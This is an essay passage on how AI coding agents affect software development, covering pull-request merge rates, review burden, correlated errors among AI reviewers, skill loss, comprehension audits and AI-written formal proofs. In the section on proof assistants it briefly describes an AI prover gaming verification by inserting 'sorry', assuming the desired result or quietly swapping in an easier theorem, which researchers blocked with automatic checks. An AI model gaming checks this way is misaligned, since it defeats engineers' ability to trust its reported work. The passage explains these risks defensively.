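*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) tracked 9,428 pull requests by AI agents in 489 popular Python projects. After adjusting for differences between projects, it estimates that maintainers merged 84% of Claude Code's pull requests, 74% of Codex's, 64% of Cursor's, 60% of GitHub Copilot's and 43% of Devin's. They merged about 85% of people's pull requests, but that figure isn't adjusted in the same way. The data end in November 2025, and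 newer agents have since replaced the ones studied.

Without the adjustment, Codex would rank ahead of people instead of behind them, because maintainers merged 5,451 of its 6,057 pull requests, or 90%. A few projects that accept nearly everything from an agent can raise its raw average, and the adjusted figure gives those projects less weight.

Agents did best on self-contained work such as documentation, dependencies and build scripts, and worse on tasks that required knowing how the rest of the program behaved. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people. The agents' changes introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate, and most of the differences were statistically insignificant. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers matched the two groups by number and period, not by task, so the agents' group may have included more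 low-risk changes, such as documentation fixes. The comparison also excluded pull requests that maintainers had rejected.

### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at their large company and analysed 2,590 survey responses. Among developers who had worked in the field before AI tools arrived, 56% said it had become harder to keep up with reviews and 22% said it had become easier. Pull requests had grown, and 47% of respondents said they encountered ones that were too large at least half the time. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

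Some of the difficulty comes from authors who haven't read their own code. One interviewee said that when asked why they hadn't done something, authors replied that the AI had written the code and they had left it unchanged. Reviewers used to adjust their effort to the author, reading a reliable colleague's work quickly and a newcomer's slowly. They can't do that if they don't know how much of the code the colleague has checked. One reviewer said that every pull request now needed as much scrutiny as an intern's.

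Respondents agreed, by 71% to 14%, that they now focused more on questions such as whether the design was right, partly because AI tools caught small mistakes first. But 62% felt that reviewing offered fewer chances to teach colleagues. These are impressions from one company, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers.

In a survey by the magazine LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits from that answer, but the answer agrees with the evidence from He and colleagues.

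In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the code's intent, not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. These answers help explain how a company can report that people review nearly everything while its reviewers are overwhelmed.

### AI reviewers and the people they assist

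An AI reviewer can read a pull request in minutes and comment on it much as a colleague would. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used AI in their own reviewing. Most thought it had made their reviews better and faster, but 54% said the AI's comments missed something important at least half the time.

Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The people with the longest queues have the most reason to try an AI reviewer, so this doesn't show that AI reviewers create work.

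Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used the February 2025 introduction of GitHub Copilot's reviewer to try to estimate the causal effect of AI code review. They compared 689 open-source maintainers who adopted the tool with 1,902 who did not, using a staggered difference-in-differences design. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and had about 14% more comments to deal with on each one.

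The extra pull requests came partly from people, who sent more in the first month but later sent fewer than in projects without the tool. Pull requests from automated accounts kept rising. When Copilot had reviewed a pull request, maintainers merged it slightly sooner if it came from a person and later if it came from an automated account. So the tool could speed up individual reviews but still increase maintainers' total work by attracting more submissions.

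Most of those automated accounts were older programs that follow fixed rules, such as proposing an update whenever a library changes, rather than AI agents. Maintainers also chose when to adopt the reviewer, and some may have done so because they expected to be busy. Xu and colleagues measured workload and speed but not faults, so their results don't show whether the merged code got better.

### When a second reviewer helps

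Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the faults in a program. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the faults. If they always miss the same faults, the pair still misses 20%.

Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between missing faults independently and missing exactly the same ones. If each reviewer misses a share m of the faults and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share they both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). With m at 20% and ρ at 0.5, they both miss 12% of the faults, three times the 4% that an independent pair would miss.

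Extra reviewers won't necessarily catch the faults that one reviewer misses if they are all copies of the same model. Suppose 10% of the faults are invisible to every copy, perhaps because the code matches a misreading of the request that all the copies share. Ten copies will still miss that 10%, however well they do on the rest.

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program shows how far people's errors can overlap. If the versions had failed independently, at most about 170 of the million test inputs should have caused two or more of them to fail. Instead, 1,255 did, and two inputs caused eight versions to fail. The experiment did not test reviewers, but a reviewer who finds the same case difficult as the code's author did is likely to miss the author's mistake.

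AI models share errors too. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in the same year that models used as judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. Neither result quantifies this for code review, and the models tested are now old, but both suggest that choosing a reviewing model from a different company than the model that wrote the code is a weak guarantee that their errors will be independent.

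Shared errors can also mislead engineers about how many faults remain. Inspectors sometimes estimate the total by multiplying the numbers of faults found by two reviewers and dividing by the number they both found. If a program has 25 faults and two independent reviewers find 20 each, they should have about 16 in common, and 20 × 20 / 16 gives the correct total of 25. If two copies of a model find the same 20 faults, the estimate is 20 × 20 / 20 = 20, and the engineers would conclude that no faults remain when there are still five.

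In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code that those agents had written. Such reviews can find real faults, as Sumner's reviewing agents did in the Bun port, but a different kind of check is more likely to catch what the agents miss. A race detector records what the threads do as the program runs, so a convincing explanation in a comment doesn't affect its results. A receptionist who knows that the clinic files patients by surname can catch a mistake that every model made because they all worked from the same incomplete request.

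### Choosing which changes people read

When people can't review every change, they can review the ones most likely to do harm. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the relevant area should review changes to payments, access rights, database structure and interfaces shared by several teams, whether a person or a machine wrote them. His company releases most low-risk changes without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without requesting a review, people review all of that engineer's changes until the engineer's record improves.

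How long a reviewer spends on a change can depend on the evidence that it works, as well as on what it does. A reviewer might spend ten minutes on a new sorting routine that has passed the clinic's two conditions on a million realistic lists, and a whole afternoon on three lines that change when the front desks take a lock. Agents could then produce far more code without anyone having to read it all, provided they also produced evidence that someone could check quickly.

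Someone still has to be accountable for code changes that nobody reads. LeadDev asked survey respondents who would be accountable if one agent wrote the code, another reviewed it and an automated system merged it; 48% chose the person who had requested the change and 14% chose the person who had approved it. *The Final Bottleneck* argues that machines can't take responsibility, so people will remain the limit on speed as long as they have to take it.

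Reviewing by risk is difficult because engineers often can't tell beforehand which changes are risky. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. Automated predictions help only somewhat. In 2013 Yasutaka Kamei and colleagues tried to predict faulty changes in eleven software projects from features such as a change's size and its author's experience. On average they caught 64% of the changes that introduced faults and classified 68% of all changes correctly.

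If 50 of 1,000 changes introduced faults, a predictor with those scores would flag 334 changes for review, including 32 of the faulty ones. The other 18 would be among the 666 changes classified as safe, which would be about half as likely as the average change to contain a fault. That reduction is useful, but those changes would still be far from safe. Newer predictors may do better, but dangerous changes can look trivial. In the Bun port, one fault was a leftover placeholder number and another was a line that looked the same in both languages.

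A team can check its judgement by having people inspect a random sample of the changes it labelled low-risk. If they find no faults in 300 of them, the fault rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/n formula. If the inspectors miss 20% of faults, the limit rises to 1.25%. A company that merges 10,000 such changes a year could then be letting through as many as 125 faulty ones, but reading only 300 changes would give it a measured limit instead of a guess.

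## Whether engineers understand the systems they approve

A reviewer can understand every line of a change without understanding the system it modifies. For example, anyone who knows the programming language can follow three lines of code that remove repeated entries from a clinic's patient list. But the reviewer can't tell from those lines that the list identifies patients only by name, so they might approve code that deletes one of two patients who share a name.

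Some engineers at AI companies say they are losing this wider knowledge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who says that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These are anecdotes, but the worry is much older than AI models.

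### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, rather than code. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and used it to mean a practical kind of knowledge. A programmer who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, and can justify why each piece is the way it is. They can also respond sensibly to a request for a change by seeing how it resembles something the program already does.

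Naur's main example was a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to handle a slightly larger language. The second group had the full documentation, including annotated code and written design discussions, but several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. It proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original group spotted the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

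The documentation contained the relevant facts, so better documentation would not obviously have helped. Naur thought the second group couldn't see which facts applied. Recognising that a new demand resembles an old one is a skill, and he doubted that people could write rules for it any more than they can for recognising a face or a tune.

Naur described a program as dead once the team that held its theory had dispersed. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results for years. People discover that it is dead when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur thought new programmers could acquire the theory by working closely with people who already had it, but could not rebuild it from the documentation alone. He suggested that a new team should usually discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

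That advice seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Engineers often take over programs from people they have never met and learn how they work by reading the code, running it, changing it and seeing what breaks. But Naur was right that this is slow, and his compiler example shows that people can make bad changes while believing they understand the design.

### When nobody ever held the theory

If a developer gives an agent a one-sentence request and merges the result, the program may never have been alive in Naur's sense. There is no original group to consult. The agent can answer questions about the code, often well, because it can reread a whole module each time, but it has to infer the reasons behind the code from the available text. If the clinic sorts by surname because an insurer requires it, and nobody wrote that down, the agent can only guess the reason.

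How well engineers know the code their agents write depends on how they use the agents. Sumner already knew the Zig version of Bun, and his agents translated it file by file, so much of what he knew about its organisation presumably still applied to the Rust version. A team that has agents build a new product from a short description starts with far less knowledge of how the code is organised.

One reply is that large programs were too big for any one person to understand long before machines wrote them. The company that He and colleagues studied had about four million lines of code in 2024. At Fagan's inspection speed of 150 lines an hour, one engineer would have needed about 13 years of full-time work to read it once. Companies managed such programs by giving each team a part and connecting the parts through interfaces, as Parnas recommended. On this view, an engineer can treat a module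 written by an agent much like one from another department or an outside supplier.

The reply is right that nobody should demand complete understanding from one person. Naur didn't demand it either, since his theory belonged to a team. But the old arrangement worked partly because, for most modules, an engineer could find someone who knew how the module worked internally. An interface lets everyone else ignore a module's internals until the module fails or needs to change. If agents wrote most of the modules and people only skimmed them, a company could have a named owner for every module but nobody who could answer a hard question about any of them.

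### Bainbridge and the loss of skill

People who supervise agents also need to keep the skills that supervision requires. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people control industrial plants, explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator watches the machine and takes over when something unusual happens. This makes the remaining job harder than the average job before automation, and the operator gets less practice at it.

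Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had usually learned by running it by hand. The plant therefore depended on skills that the next generation would have no chance to learn. She also noted that people are bad at watching for rare events, and that an operator can't check a computer's decisions one by one if the computer makes them faster and weighs more factors than a person can. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely intervene.

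Much of this carries over to software. The senior engineers who now review agents' code learned by writing and debugging code themselves, and the faults that reach them are increasingly ones that agents couldn't fix. The comparison is weaker on time pressure, because a plant operator may have only minutes to act, while an engineer can often restore an earlier version and investigate for days.

### A trial of learning with AI

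*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers learn less when an AI model helps them. Its 52 participants used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several activities concurrently. Each had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks: writing a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and fetching records while handling missing ones.

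Half the participants, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, on average, than those without it. Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, although 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. If scores followed a bell curve, the average developer with AI would have ranked at about the 23rd percentile of those without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

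The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging. The gap was widest for debugging and narrowest for reading code, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and they plotted these scores without giving exact figures. With 26 people in each group, the trial is decent evidence that the AI group learned less overall, but weak evidence about any one skill.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about debugging because it had more errors to fix. The median developer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio handles concurrent functions, which the quiz also tested.

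They then watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how each person had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
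| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven developers who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. This doesn't prove that asking conceptual questions protects learning, because the groups are tiny and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the curious ones might have scored well anyway.

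The trial lasted about an hour, the quiz followed immediately, and none of the participants needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with coding agents, which require less of the user than a chat assistant does. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and so had no commercial reason to want this result.

Other trials have found mixed effects of AI on learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile, and the gain was still there a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such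 trials, reports that the gain went mainly to students who had the assistant explain things, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they had to work alone. The survey also describes trials, with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help lowered later performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. The harm therefore seems to come from handing over the work, though a trial that told people how to use the assistant would test this better.

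### Whether the next developer has more trouble

If developers understand their AI-assisted code less well, whoever inherits it might have more trouble changing it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) set out the experiment's plan and research questions in advance.

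In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the others and produced code of similar quality. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with a score, made by Borg's employer CodeScene, that penalises more than 25 patterns known to make code hard to follow.

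He and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence against a maintainability penalty. It is good evidence about small programs and the assistants of late 2024, when developers still put most changes together themselves. Borg and colleagues note that the experiment largely predates coding agents.

The result is compatible with Shen and Tamkin's, because they tested what the first developer had learned, while Borg and colleagues tested how readable the code was to a newcomer. Every developer in the second phase was new to the code, whether or not AI had helped write it, and none could consult the person who wrote it. The experiment therefore excluded the advantage that Naur thought mattered most. An AI-assisted program might be just as easy for a newcomer to extend and still be worse for the company because its original developer can no longer explain it.

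### How much reviewers say about each line

Code reviews used to be one way for engineers to learn how a system worked, so Bodkin and colleagues looked at whether people were paying less attention in them. They compared merged pull requests from early 2024 with those from the nine months to June 2026, using 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. By the later period, about 17% of submitted pull requests carried some trace of an AI tool, such as a signature the tool had added. The true share is higher because many tools leave no trace.

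| | No AI detected, early 2024 | No AI detected, June 2026 | AI detected, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| The same, weighting projects by number of regular contributors | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| Comments per thousand lines reviewed | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

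The first row suggests that people skip review more often when AI wrote the code, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the projects by their regular contributors. A few busy projects can dominate the average in the first row.

A similar correction applies to accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, usually with the help of automation. Bodkin and colleagues put these accounts in a separate group, which the table leaves out. People reviewed only 20% of the group's pull requests in June 2026, down from about half in early 2024. The June figure was 44% among projects that were active throughout the study, so much of the apparent drop came from new or newly active projects. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone and did not check how much of its code came from AI.

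Comments per thousand lines still fall after these corrections, but the fall overstates how much less reviewers are saying, because pull requests grew a great deal over the same period. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, and AI-written pull requests got as many comments as the others (last two rows, calculated from the study's totals). The line counts also include generated files and outside code that nobody would normally comment on.

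Comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, since a reviewer can write many about variable names without understanding the system. Bodkin and colleagues treat the numbers as a reason to look more closely at a team, and propose examining its members directly.

### Comprehension audits

In a proposed *comprehension audit*, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an important component or experiment, and study it without telling the team. They then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The team may use software to find and display things, but not to analyse the work or compose answers.

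For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to give an adequate answer, but no one has to know everything. The auditors look for signs that this person already understood that aspect when the team approved the work. The team doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can.

If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work, and the company would have to pause any release that depended on it until the auditors verified that someone understood it. After repeated failures, the company would have to suspend the unit's right to release anything and withdraw affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues say the company should not punish individuals, partly so that people have less reason to bluff.

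They illustrate the method with an invented case, which Claude drafted and they edited. A team has built software, mostly with agents, that trains several versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team lead describes the design well. When the auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, he says the software excludes it. The code fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so an unfinished run could win. The team had reviewed every pull request and passed every automatic check, but the gap was exposed only by a follow-up question.

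Auditors could sample only a small part of a laboratory's work. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 25%, 17 audits would give a 99% chance of including a failure. With f at 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. This assumes the auditors always recognise a team that doesn't understand its work. A small programme might therefore detect a general loss of understanding, but it would leave most individual components unexamined.

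Nobody has tried such an audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which they estimate would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the laboratory's, or roughly 52 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' initial training. The pilot would test whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time. They concede that if it found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit was bad at detecting ignorance. The pilot also wouldn't show whether teams that pass release fewer faults, which is what a company would most want to know before stopping work over a failed interview.

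A laboratory that pays its auditors, or can end their access, also has some power over the grades they give, so Bodkin and colleagues would eventually like governments to require external audits. They designed the method for companies that automate AI research and plan to extend it to ordinary software later. Spending 52 hours per audit would be hard to justify for software such as a clinic's booking system.

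### Evidence in place of understanding

Engineers could instead demand good evidence about what the software does, and care less about whether anyone can explain it. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of this called *evidence-centric inspection*. Because people can't read everything agents produce, engineers would judge whether they have enough reason to rely on it. They would check whether the result meets the requirements, what the agent assumed, which decisions mattered and where the agent was uncertain. They would also keep monitoring the software after release and treat it as provisional. The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiment.

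The list of evidence includes both tests and agents' summaries of their own assumptions. An engineer can rerun a test independently, but a summary is just more machine-generated text and may omit the assumption that matters.

The general case for relying on evidence is still strong, because engineers can sometimes verify a system without understanding it, and understanding it is often not enough to rule out faults. Hillis couldn't explain why his evolved network sorted, but anyone could prove that it did by running 65,536 tests. Lee's group understood Ptolemy II as well as anyone could, but the software still deadlocked.

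However, evidence covers only what somebody thought to check. Only someone who knows the clinic would think to test a list with two people named Anna Berg. Understanding also matters more when the program has to change, which was Naur's concern. Tests can show that a proposed patch works today, but the original programmers in the case he described could see that it would spoil the design for the next ten years. He et al. regard how much a person must understand before code ships as an open question.

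Whether someone needs to understand the code probably differs between parts of the same program. The clinic doesn't need anyone to understand its sorting routine, because a few lines of code check every list, and an agent can write a new routine if a list fails the check. It would be reckless to have no one who understands the rules for when each front desk takes a lock. A mistake there might cause one double booking a year, no simple check of the output would explain it, and an agent asked to rewrite the code could easily make the failure rarer without removing it.

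## Machine-checked proof and the specification it depends on

An engineer proves a program correct by showing, from the meaning of each instruction, that the program meets its specification for every input. Until recently, few engineers could write such proofs, because they are long and require rare expertise. Computers have been able to check proofs for decades, and AI models can now find many of them.

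### A proof about five lines of code

Suppose the clinic wants to know the total length of the day's appointments. A list called `minutes` holds n lengths, numbered from 0, and this program adds them up:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + minutes[i]
    i = i + 1
```

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare proposed writing claims about programs in the form {P} C {Q}, now called a *Hoare triple*. It means that if condition P holds before the code C runs, condition Q will hold when C finishes. Here P, the *precondition*, is that the list contains exactly n lengths, and Q, the *postcondition*, is that `total` equals their sum.

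The loop can run any number of times, so an engineer can't prove the triple by following every step. The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds each time the program reaches the `while` line. A suitable one is that i lies between 0 and n, and `total` is the sum of the first i lengths. The engineer then checks three things:

- The invariant holds at the start, when i and `total` are both 0, because the sum of no lengths is 0.
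- Each pass through the loop preserves it. Adding `minutes[i]` turns the sum of the first i lengths into the sum of the first i + 1, and the last line raises i to match.
- It gives the right answer at the end. The loop stops only when i is at least n, and the invariant keeps i from going past n, so i equals n and `total` is the sum of the whole list.

An ordinary Hoare triple doesn't guarantee that the program finishes. Proving that it does requires a separate argument, which is easy here because i increases by one on every pass until it reaches n.

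Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. If the engineer left out the condition that i never exceeds n, the last check would fail even though the program is correct.

Triples also combine in sequence. If one piece of code takes the program from P to R and the next takes it from R to Q, together they take it from P to Q. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) explains that engineers can therefore prove each function separately. The caller has to make the function's precondition true and can then rely on its postcondition, so the two conditions express Parnas's narrow interface in mathematical notation.

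Triples in real systems look much the same. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from seL4, a small operating system kernel. The precondition is roughly that no pointer leads to a missing object and that two slots hold valid access permissions. The code swaps the contents of the slots, and the postcondition is that there is still no pointer to a missing object.

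### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

A person can make a mistake in a proof as easily as in a program. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), the user states a theorem and builds a proof with commands called tactics. A small component, the *kernel*, checks every step against the rules of logic. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, argues for a kernel of only a few thousand lines so that people can inspect all of it.

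Finding a proof can take years, but a computer can check one mechanically. If an AI model writes a step that doesn't follow, the proof assistant's kernel rejects it and the model has to try again. Engineers can therefore accept a proof of 200,000 lines without reading it or trusting whoever wrote it.

Engineers do have to check that the prover has proved the intended theorem. Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Rocq has a similar command, `Admitted`. An AI agent could also add the desired result as an assumption, or quietly replace the theorem with an easier one. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) therefore surrounded their agent with automatic checks that blocked all of these.

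A proof's *trusted base* is the set of components and assumptions that must be right for the proof to mean anything. It includes the kernel, the specification, the compiler, the supporting code that runs beneath the program, and the hardware. Engineers can reduce some of the risk of error by building independent versions of a component. According to de Moura's slides *Lean* (2026), programmers have written independent Lean kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a fault.

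### Solvers and proof assistants

Verification languages such as Dafny and Verus (for Rust code) automate more of the work. The programmer writes the precondition, postcondition and invariant next to the code. The tool turns the checks into logical formulas and passes them to a *solver*, which searches for values that would make a formula false. If the solver proves there are none, the check succeeds. For the appointment program, the programmer would supply the invariant and the solver would complete most of the remaining proof.

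*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a trade-off between automated solvers and proof assistants. Proof assistants support a wider range of mathematical reasoning, but proofs take longer to write in them. The solver is also a large program, and it is usually part of the trusted base because no small kernel checks its answers.

De Moura objects that solvers give an AI model too little feedback, often reporting only success or failure, whereas a proof assistant shows what remains to be proved after each step. He adds that solver-based proofs often break when the solver changes or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning. He has a stake in Lean, and models have often done better with solvers in the vericoding results below. The distinction is also becoming less sharp, since Lean's `grind` tactic borrows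 methods from solvers but produces an ordinary proof for the kernel to check.

### What proofs used to cost

seL4 is the standard example of how expensive proof was. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the figures for 2009, when the kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. At the same rate, a proof about the million-line Rust version of Bun would take some 2,300 person-years.

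Kleppmann, a computer scientist, points out that for most software, faults were expected to cost less than proving their absence. He expects AI models to change this by writing the proofs. He also thinks they make proof more desirable, because he would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. Engineers could then ignore the generated code, as they already ignore the machine code a compiler produces. He thinks the hard part will become writing the specification, which he considers far easier than writing the proof by hand.

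De Moura makes much the same case and suggests a way to make specifications easier. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification for a fast one. The clinic could start with a program that repeatedly takes the alphabetically first name left on the list. It is easy to see that this sorts the names. An agent could then write a faster program and prove that the two give the same output for every list.

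Machine-checked proof works best when the software has a simple specification. For seL4, He and Li's group put the simplest abstract specification at about 3,000 lines, compared with roughly 10,000 lines of C. Someone who trusted the kernel's proof completely would still have to read those 3,000 lines to know what had been proved.

### What AI models can prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, measured how far models had got by September 2025. In *vericoding*, a model receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and the proof. Each of nine models usually had five attempts at a task, and saw the error messages from the previous attempt. There were more than 2,000 tasks in each language for this comparison:

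| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs have to handle machine integers, which have a limited size. In Verus, the engineer has to prove that the appointment program's total never becomes too large to store. Dafny's integers have no size limit, so the program doesn't need that proof there. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did badly in Lean because most of the Lean in their training data was mathematics.

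Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models are now old. Later work has tried agents on proofs from real verified systems. Kan and colleagues used Iris, a Rocq library for proving properties of parallel programs that share memory. Experts have developed Iris for more than a decade. The researchers deleted the proofs of all 4,257 *lemmas* (intermediate theorems) in its four main parts and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to replace them. The agent had no internet access and up to thirty retries per lemma.

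It proved every lemma in about 380 hours of model time, 79% of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of Rust's standard libraries and all 318 in a library about regular languages. Earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight of those 318.

Iris is public, so the model may have seen the original proofs during training. Kan and colleagues reply that the model's proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial cases. They also gave it 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, and it proved those too, although most or all of the underlying mathematics already existed in Rocq.

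The larger limitation is that human experts had supplied the lemmas. They had chosen the definitions, decided what was worth proving and broken the argument into steps, most of which took the model a few minutes each. The appointment program would be similarly easy to verify for someone who already had the invariant. The result is strong evidence that models can now fill in expert-level proofs, but much weaker evidence that they can plan one for a new system.

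Results on seL4 are good but less complete. A system built by He and colleagues combined a small, specially trained model with tools that repaired the model's suggestions and discarded steps with known counterexamples. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in their benchmark, compared with under 10% for an earlier trained system. Experts working with it wrote 71% less of the proof themselves.

De Moura's slides describe how Ilya Sergey used Claude to write new proofs verifying part of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, and would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies. Tan tried a different system on a whole cryptography library and reported weak preliminary results. Other agents, however, have helped to verify a version of the xv6 kernel.

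Engineers also have to maintain proofs as the code changes. The seL4 team used the term *proof engineering* for organising a proof so that a small change doesn't force people to redo much of it. ImperialViolet (2026), a programming blog, suggests that this organisation may matter less if a model can repair the proof each time. Its evidence is one small project, a Zstandard decompressor written in Lean.

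In *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026), Hickey reports that asking an agent to specify and verify its own code raised the cost for all five Rust components tested. The cost rose by a factor of less than 1.4 for three components and up to 2.9 for the worst. The test covered only single components and one model, but the increase is tiny compared with seL4's 20 person-years.

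### What the zlib theorem leaves out

The choice of theorem determines what a proof guarantees, as a rewrite of the compression library zlib shows. Kim Morrison, an engineer on the Lean project, had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean, run the library's existing tests and prove properties of the result. The main theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original, at every compression level.

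The theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the input or to be in a format that other programs can read, so a compressor and decompressor that merely copied their input would satisfy it. It also covers only files that this compressor produced, not damaged files or files from other programs.

Other evidence fills some of these gaps. Claude proved the same round trip for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method inside both formats. It also proved theorems about the codes and checksums the formats use, and about the bits the compressor writes. The existing tests also help, because a program that only copied its input would fail any test that decompressed a real zlib file.

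A better theorem would connect the program to the published standard. Senjak (2018) had already translated the DEFLATE standard into Coq and tested the translation. He also proved that a compressor reversed his decompressor, apparently for the first time. Claude's round-trip proof was therefore not new mathematics, but it was new for a general-purpose model to produce such a proof with little human guidance.

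*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which another Claude agent searched the Lean program for faults. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't assume the code was perfect and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program 105 million times, and found two faults.

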